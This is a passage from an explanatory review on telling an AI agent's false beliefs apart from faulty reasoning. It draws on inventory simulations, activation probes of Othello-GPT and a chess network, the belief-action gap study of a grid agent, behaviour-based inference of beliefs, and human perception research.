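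JEV's 183 errors on these states partly support the first explanation. In 37% of them, JEV gave every fact and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately but chose an action that did not fit, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. In another 41%, it gave every fact correctly but the wrong sub-goal. Those errors could come from a wrong world model or from faulty reasoning, because the factual questions asked only about the present state and did not test whether JEV could predict the effects of its actions. Asking "If the robot uses the sink now, will the mug be clean?" would help to tell which.

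The large gain from naming the sub-goal does not show what caused the wrong actions. The researchers derived each correct sub-goal from the correct actions, so naming it rules out many of the wrong options and would help whatever the cause. GPT-6.1 also acted correctly in 95% of states but named the correct sub-goal in only 35%, so good action does not always depend on the sub-goal as the researchers defined it.

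When the reasoning is at fault and nobody can write the rules as code, training is another possible fix. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has. Using reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning narrowed the gap in noughts and crosses and in simple tasks where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

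### Correct diagnoses and bad orders

Over a longer task, a model can recognise a problem and still misjudge how it will develop. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four language models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and changes in demand, affected costs. Each week the model read noisy reports, wrote an assessment of the situation and placed an order.

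For comparison, Deb and Krishnan wrote a program that received the same reports. It used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, simulated about 200 possible futures and chose the order with the lowest expected cost. They also ran a simple rule that topped up the stock to a fixed level and ignored the reports about hidden conditions. A model's skill score shows how far it got from the simple rule's cost to the program's:

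skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of program)

In one simulation, the simple rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 relative to the simple rule and the program saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table gives the results over all the simulations.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill score |
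|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than the rule that ignored the reports. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on correct beliefs. That conclusion assumes that the written statements reflect the beliefs behind the orders and that naming a problem means understanding it.

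In the $8,539 simulation, Claude correctly diagnosed a congested port but later declined to order more stock because 104 units were already on the way. Those units were held up by the congestion, and Claude finished with four weeks of empty shelves. If Claude expected them to arrive in time, its belief about the port was correct but its model of what would follow was wrong. In another simulation, DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already in transit and it was selling only about 20 a week.

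The comparison program also had an advantage, because it used the exact probabilities that each problem would begin, continue or end, whereas the models received only a verbal description. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from the models not knowing how long disruptions last. Asking them each week when the delayed units would arrive, as well as what was wrong, would help separate the two faults. If Claude had forecast the delay correctly and still ordered nothing, the case for an inference error would be much stronger.

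## Looking inside the network for what the agent represents

When researchers ask an agent factual questions, it answers in a separate run, so its answers may not match the information it had when it acted. Researchers can look for that information in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. They train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to predict a fact about the world from those numbers. If the probe works on new cases, the activations carry information about the fact. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes, a method called causal intervention.

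### The board inside Othello-GPT

The classic demonstration used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of the squares played, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

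Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on a network with random weights. Linear probes, which only weight and add the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why linear probes for disc colour had done poorly on Othello-GPT in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and those roles swap colours every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate. A poor probe result can therefore mean that researchers looked for the fact in the wrong form.

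For the causal test, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The adjustment reduced errors from 2.68 per position, when the predictions still fitted the original board, to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

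### A wrong board, or a right board badly used

Researchers can use these tools to investigate why Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move. Suppose it is Black's turn, Black has discs on B2 and C2, and D2 is empty. Playing D2 would be illegal because it would trap no white discs in any direction, but the network predicts it anyway. The disc on C2 was white until Black flipped it earlier in the game. If it were still white, Black could trap it by playing D2.

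| What the probe reads on C2 | D2 on the decoded board | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| White (wrong) | Legal | False state belief |
| Black (right) | Illegal | Inference error |

Researchers can check the first diagnosis with a substitution test, by editing the network's activations. If they set C2 to black and the network stops predicting D2, the false belief about C2 caused the wrong prediction.

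The table can be misleading late in a game. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the correct board and which first contained the correct set of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. Few squares are empty by then and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that doesn't require the whole board. When it does, a wrong square on the decoded board may be unrelated to an illegal move. But editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions as intended, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcut.

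Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that illegal moves also become more likely late in the game, with the total probability Othello-GPT gives them rising to 7.1% by move 58. They sorted the violations by the rule broken: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, or making a move that only the other player could make. Linear probes could distinguish these kinds from one another and from legal moves. This does not show what causes the violations, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, but the kind of violation suggests where to look for the cause. For example, a network that confused whose turn it was would swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board, and could then play a move that was legal only for its opponent.

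A probe may also decode the board correctly from a network that doesn't use it to choose a move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes Othello networks with one to eight layers. Probes could read the board from one-layer networks, the smallest of which played legal moves about 95% of the time. Edits to the decoded board showed that these networks did not use it to choose their moves, but that a four-layer network did.

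*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found a similar split in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Probes perfectly separated legal boards from ones no game could reach, but the models still proposed moves on the impossible boards. This is weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because part of the probes' success came from superficial differences in counts and nobody had trained the models to flag impossible boards.

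### The limits of legal moves as evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that legal moves are weak evidence that a program represents the board. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

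Their stricter tests compare whole sequences of moves. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should have at least one continuation that only one of them allows. The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the turns these networks predicted were valid, and the current location appeared to be readable from their activations. But the street maps implied by their predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers, and their routes failed when the researchers forced detours. A network like this can represent its current location correctly and still be wrong about where the next turn leads.

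The Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Cao and colleagues write that the second network could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board.

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks carry over to new tasks. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, although Newton's law holds in all of them.

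Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They conclude that such networks tend to group boards that have the same legal moves. An engineer who compares every decoded square with the real board may therefore find "false beliefs" about details the network never needed. If several descriptions of the state can be decoded, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses.

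Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They retested the idea on seven language models, matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and concluded that the models learn its layout. The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain the layout without relying on it when it learns something new.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

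Researchers have located inference inside a network, as well as beliefs about the current state. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, so that it proposes moves after processing the board once. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

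In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though that move is to a different square. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run.

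Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. At one layer, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

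A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave a different one. The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects.

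These are unusually clear inference errors. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The researchers also checked whether the training objective was at fault by running the search that produces Leela's training targets. That search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the objective favoured the solution.

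The cause seems to be a late preference for safe play. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same shift on a general set of puzzles, the network solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The shift may therefore work partly by favouring aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles, as well as by helping the network keep a solution it had already found.

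### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of error. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, which had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step the model received the whole grid and was told whether it held the key. It then reasoned in writing and moved up, down, left or right. The study covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

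Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these estimates gave a probability for every possible state, called the decoded belief. The researchers decoded the belief at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. For the first reading, they made the model choose a move without reasoning. They also used inverse reinforcement learning to find the state values that best explained the model's own moves. An action's value is the value of the state it leads to.

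Let b(s) be the probability of state s in the decoded belief, Q(s, a) the value of action a in that state, and c the action the agent chose. The expected regret is the sum of two terms:

R = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) Q(s, a) − Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) Q(s, c)

I = Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) Q(s, a)

R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not taking the best single action under the decoded belief. I, the value of knowing the state, is how much the agent could gain on average by learning the state before choosing an action.

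Suppose the decoded belief gives a 60% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B.

| Action | Value in cell A | Value in cell B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2. The best single action was up, with an expected value of 6, so R is 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that knew its cell would go up in A and right in B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so I is 8 − 6 = 2. The expected regret is R + I = 6.

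R measures inference error, as the loss by the agent's own estimates does in the three-routes example. The term I does not measure world-model error in the same way. Suppose the decoded belief is certain that the agent is in cell A, and the agent goes up, but it is really in cell B. Both R and I would be zero, although going right would have been worth 5 more. To catch a confident false belief, researchers have to compare the decoded belief with the true state.

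### What changed after reasoning

The first three rows of the table cover all the decisions, and the others cover states that the probes had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe accuracy, has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
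| Probe accuracy, door open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy, exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe accuracy, position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs but did not make the beliefs more precise. They also suggest that some failures come from how the model turns information into action. The first conclusion depends heavily on how well they measured R.

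The inferred values are a weak point because they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the fitted values rank the wrong move first, the model's preferred move counts as a loss in R. When the decoded belief is certain, R is zero only if the model chooses a move that the fitted values rank highest. R therefore partly measures how badly the values fit, and the better fit after reasoning could lower R without any change in how the model uses its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not share a common scale.

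A control experiment partly answers this objection. In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers fitted the values to shortest-path moves instead of the model's own moves, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations evidently contain enough information to rank moves well. But shortest paths follow one consistent rule, while the model chose its moves partly at random and may not have had a fixed ranking of states.

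A less certain decoded belief can also lower R by itself. In the two-cell example, this can happen if the decoded belief becomes less certain of cell A while the agent still always goes right and the values stay the same.

| Probability of cell A | R | I | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

R falls and I rises, as in the experiment, even though the agent acts the same way. More generally, suppose a vague belief is the average of several sharper ones. If the action and values stay fixed, the average regret stays the same, so any fall in R is matched by an equal rise in I. In the experiment, a rise in I matched about half the fall in R over all decisions, and about three quarters of it in states that were new to the probes. Vagueness could therefore account for much of the change. The rest is a fall in total regret, which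 might come from better moves or better-fitting values.

A decoded belief can also be vague when the model is not unsure. The whole grid was in the model's prompt throughout, but the probes read only the last three tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt or the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, those tokens may mainly carry the next move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), whose grid the study borrowed, found a similar shift from the surroundings towards the next action. The position could still be available elsewhere in the text. In 15 states, gpt-oss-20b identified every neighbouring wall correctly when asked, while the probes after reasoning were right 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the direction.

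*Before the Choice* (2026) similarly warns that a probe's failure to find information does not prove the information is absent. In its experiment, a model chose competently between two actions, but a probe failed to find the information the researchers were looking for. A simple baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5% on their test, against 2.0% for the probe. Accurate probes should also be compared with such a baseline, because they may succeed using clues that are just as easy to find in the text.

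### Separate evidence from the model's answers

The grid study's better evidence for a gap between belief and action comes from three decisions and does not depend on R. In each, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These look like inference errors because knowing about the wall was enough to rule out the move, but the researchers chose them from a small set of failures.

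Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points, made the model choose a move, and asked it six questions: whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether the model had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

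This makes it unlikely that corrected beliefs about those six facts caused most of the changes. It does not rule out other false beliefs, because the questions did not cover the location of the goal or the route to it, just as the questions about the robot did not cover whether its mug was clean.

### Editing the reasoning and the activations

To test what controls the action, the researchers gave the model a prompt together with the beginning of the reasoning it had written for a different decision, where it had chosen another move, and then made it choose. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. This held whether they borrowed about a tenth of the reasoning or nearly all of it.

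Adding a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was the correct move could have a similar effect. When the model gave less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

The written reasoning influences the action, but these experiments do not show whether it changes the model's beliefs or its inference. Borrowed reasoning can describe a different position, and a model that accepted the description could then reason correctly from a false belief. The added sentence gives the answer, so the model can follow it without using any facts about the grid. Changing only the position stated in the reasoning would be a better test of belief.

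Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning because a probe there could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. The model could still use the rest of the prompt and reasoning, which may have limited the effect.

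Okcu and colleagues rightly say that these failures do not show that the information is unused, and none of the edits targeted the decoded position, key or door. With Othello-GPT, researchers changed one decoded fact and checked whether the moves fitted the changed board. A comparable test would change the decoded "no key" to "has key" in an agent that has not yet found the key, then check whether it heads for the door. If it did, that would be evidence that the agent acts on the belief the probe reads, which is an assumption behind R.

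## Working out what an agent believes from what it chooses

Overseers may not be able to probe or edit an agent's network, or question the agent about its beliefs. If they have only a record of its choices, a false belief and bad planning may explain that record equally well.

### One record, two explanations

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer through a tunnel or along a coast road, and it aims to arrive as soon as possible.

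| Route | First stretch (minutes) | Rest of the trip (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coast road | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The robot takes the coast road every day. It may plan well but wrongly believe that the tunnel route takes 40 minutes. Or it may know all the true times but compare only the first stretch of each route. A longer record of the same choice would not help distinguish these explanations, because both predict the coast road every time.

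A new choice could separate the two explanations. Suppose roadworks add 15 minutes near the end of the coast road, and the robot knows about them. The coast road now takes 45 minutes, so a robot that plans well but thinks the tunnel takes 40 will switch to the tunnel. A short-sighted robot will stay on the coast road, where the first stretch is still shorter. But a robot that stays might also be a good planner that thinks the tunnel takes an hour. Showing it reliable evidence of the tunnel's true time would then help tell which it is, because a good planner would switch and a short-sighted one would not.

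### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour settles such questions without further assumptions. They ask whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, given that people are often irrational. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Their argument has six steps:

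1. Assume that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching for longer could add nothing.
2. Every reward function is compatible with this behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed actions.
3. The observer might therefore choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. But running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
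4. Some absurd pairs are about that simple. One combines a planner that always outputs the observed actions with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This second pair makes the person perfectly rational.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complex. It has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay for chocolate. The behaviour does not contain this information.
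6. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair leaves the behaviour the same and the complexity almost the same. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who pursues an aim fairly well from someone who wants the opposite and plans backwards.

Some steps are more secure than others. The second has a two-line proof. The claims about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. The fifth is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. But the sixth step does not depend on the fifth, and it is enough to rule out using simplicity to identify what the person wants.

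They count false beliefs among the ways people depart from rationality, so their planner includes both the person's world model and their inference. Separating the two gives three unknowns: world model, inference and aim. The second step still works, because an inference procedure that ignores the other two and outputs the observed actions is compatible with any beliefs and any aim, so knowing the aim does not solve the problem. Reversing both the robot's belief about which route is faster and its rule for choosing also leaves its action unchanged. Suppose the coast road takes 30 minutes and the other route takes 20. A robot that wrongly believes the other route takes 40 minutes and picks the faster route will take the coast road, as will a robot that knows the correct times and picks the slower route.

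Such judgements are still possible despite this result. People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. An investigator also has to assume something about how the agent plans or what it wants, and the diagnosis will depend on that assumption.

### Extracting a world model from competent choices

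One option is to assume that the agent is good at achieving its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent reveal how its environment works. The proof applies when the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must also see the full state and not choose at random. The observer sets the agent's goals, so they are known.

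Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must meet a regret bound, which means its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The observer extracts the probabilities by offering either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time. The observer gives the robot ten tries and lets it succeed either by opening the door at most r times or by opening it more than r times. Each option requires a different first move, so the observer can tell from that move which option the robot has chosen.

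| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As r rises, a perfect robot switches options at seven. It would do so only if a push opened the door between about 65% and 74% of the time, so the observer can estimate that probability without touching the door. With 100 tries, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

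For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a true probability p satisfies:

|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 6.9 percentage points if n is 100 and 2.2 points if n is 1,000. Long goals reveal a lot even about agents that often fail. With δ at 0.9 and n at 1,000, the error is still at most 6.5 points. An agent that is good only at one-step goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work.

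The method can also work when an agent fails completely at some goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent tested did as badly as possible on some goals. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that cannot see the full state.

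### When a planning error looks like a false belief

This method is poor at diagnosing failures because it relies on the agent being competent. Suppose the robot knows that its push works 70% of the time but miscalculates and chooses "more than seven" over "at most seven", so that it switches at eight instead of seven. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the robot put the probability between 74% and 84%. Allowing a larger δ would widen the margin of error but would not show whether the mistake came from the robot's belief or its arithmetic. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that activation probes may do better in such cases.

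They also describe a version that assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model. An investigator can then use the same questions to recover the agent's beliefs, including false ones. But investigators usually want to know whether the agent plans well, and this version assumes most of the answer, whereas an observer can at least measure success in the real world.

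Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, make a narrower claim. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will violate any regret bound with δ below 1 if the goals are long enough. They therefore certify transition probabilities one at a time, each being the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

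For the door, the robot in their method chooses between opening it exactly r times in ten tries and exactly r + 1 times. A robot that knows the true probability should prefer exactly seven openings, which has a 27% chance, to exactly eight, which has a 23% chance. Its preference therefore switches at r = 7, and the method estimates the probability as (7 + 0.5)/(10 + 1), or 68%. The method certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in the range that the robot's choices imply for the chosen δ.

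A robot that mistakenly preferred exactly eight openings would lose an eighth of its chance of success, so the method would certify the transition with δ at 0.2 but not at 0.1. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because the agent may have planned badly or had an inaccurate model. They also prove that when an agent does badly enough on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour would be competent. Finding such a model is therefore not evidence that the agent believes it.

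Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data, but it gives a tighter guarantee. In one comparison with goals of depth 100, the maximum error was 0.67 percentage points, versus 5.31 under the earlier bound.

In a maze with 625 states, agents reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified ones. The researchers gave the agents a good planner and an incomplete map, so the failures came from the map. The experiment does not show how the method would perform on agents with a good map and a bad planner.

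### Assuming a pattern in the mistakes

To explain an agent's failures, researchers have to assume what kinds of mistakes it makes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people plan well from false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Their method takes the person's goal as known and searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely. It allows for some randomness in people's choices, but assumes they choose an action more often the better they expect its results to be.

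Many different beliefs can explain behaviour on a single task. Someone who always steers towards the same landing site, for example, might believe that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues narrow the possibilities by finding one set of beliefs that explains behaviour on several tasks with different goals. They can also assume that any effect a person expects from an action is the real effect of one of the available actions.

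In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. The players often crashed, as if they were underestimating gravity. Their actions were best explained by a belief that the game was slower than it really was. Software then used these inferred beliefs to work out what each player expected to happen, and fired the thrusters that would bring it about. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

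This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system behaves but plan with a simplified model of it because the full one is too demanding. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could have helped players who understood the game but couldn't plan fast enough.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) assumes instead that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. In its model, an agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a limited way ahead, or carry out an action it did not intend. A program uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's original goal from its actions, allowing for these mistakes.

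The researchers compared the program's inferences with those of people watching animations. In one puzzle, an agent that wanted a red gem used up a key on the first of two locked doors without collecting the other keys it needed. Both people and the program identified its goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach the gem. A standard program, which allowed for random slips but not short-sighted planning, shifted towards a yellow gem that the agent could reach without a key. In another task, people understood that an agent stacking letters to spell "paer" meant "pear", while the standard program favoured "reap". Across all the animations, the full program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two tasks.

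These results are about recognising goals, but the type of mistake can be harder to identify. Someone who goes back for their keys after one step out of the house may have made a slip, while someone who gets to the bus stop first more likely failed to plan ahead. In the spelling task, the standard program did well on planning mistakes that took only one or two moves to undo, perhaps because they looked like slips. When asked to describe what had gone wrong, participants in that task correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

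The method of Reddy and colleagues would attribute the robot's choice of the coast road to a false belief about the tunnel, and the method of Alanqary and colleagues would attribute it to short-sighted planning. Neither method allows for the other explanation. A method that allowed for both would need data from a wider range of trips to distinguish them. A false belief about the tunnel should affect only choices that involve the tunnel, whereas short-sighted planning should cause mistakes wherever the route with the quicker start takes longer overall, even if neither route has a tunnel.

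### The dispute over human perception

Researchers who study human perception face the same problem when people give different answers to the same question. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of this variability comes from wrong assumptions and approximate calculations, especially in complex tasks. In many models, the variability instead comes from random noise in the brain.

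One example is a politician who gets weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and another that asks 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll 90% of the weight, but a politician who thinks the polls are the same size will give each 50%. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week, and the politician's estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.6. The extra variation comes from giving too much weight to the smaller poll, which amplifies its sampling noise, and not from any noise the politician added.

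The politician has calculated correctly from a false belief about the polls, which is a world-model error, though Beck and colleagues call it suboptimal inference. Another politician might know the sizes of the polls and take a simple average to save effort. The weekly estimates would be identical, but this would be an inference error.

The argument shows that wrong assumptions can cause variability, but not how much of the variability in people they cause. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues measured where errors arose in a card task. Participants saw two to 16 cards with tilted patterns and decided which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but a single card was weak evidence.

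Errors could arise when people saw the cards, when they weighed and combined the evidence, or when they selected a response. Errors in selecting a response should not increase with the number of cards, but the observed variability did, so selection could not be the main source. Errors in seeing the cards could explain the increase only if people could not distinguish tilts less than about 20 degrees apart, but in a separate test on single cards they could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. Most of the errors therefore arose when people weighed and combined the evidence.

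Drugowitsch and colleagues then divided these errors into systematic departures from Bayes' rule and unsystematic imprecision, which accounted for about two thirds. This suggests that fixed false beliefs were not the main cause, because they should produce the same mistake whenever the same cards appear. However, *Noise in Cognition*, a review, notes that calculations without randomness might also explain this result. For example, participants' choices leaned slightly towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, and a calculation that carries over earlier results can give different answers to the same cards without any noise. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) later reported work showing that variable behaviour can result from poor assumptions instead of noise in neurons.

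Systematic errors are not necessarily false beliefs either. When people predict the next item in a sequence, they often give too much weight to recent items. This would make sense if they believed that the pattern kept changing. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that people could do the same while correctly believing that the pattern is fixed, if precise calculation is costly. In its model, the cost λ weakens the evidence at every update:

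new belief ∝ (old belief × likelihood of the new item)<sup>1/(1 + λ)</sup>

If λ is 0.25, the exponent is 0.8, and an item from ten steps ago counts for 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, as much as the latest one. A belief that the pattern is changing produces about the same fading, so it may not be possible to tell the two explanations apart from the predictions alone.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by supplying part of the world model. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed participants the prior distribution they needed for an estimation task, so they did not have to learn it from experience. This removed faulty learning of the prior as an explanation for errors, but Acerbi and colleagues found that responses still varied, partly because participants misjudged the distribution in front of them and partly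 because their decision process was itself variable. An investigator who gives an agent the correct facts still has to check that it has read them correctly before blaming its reasoning for any remaining errors.

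## Finding the fault in an agent's written record

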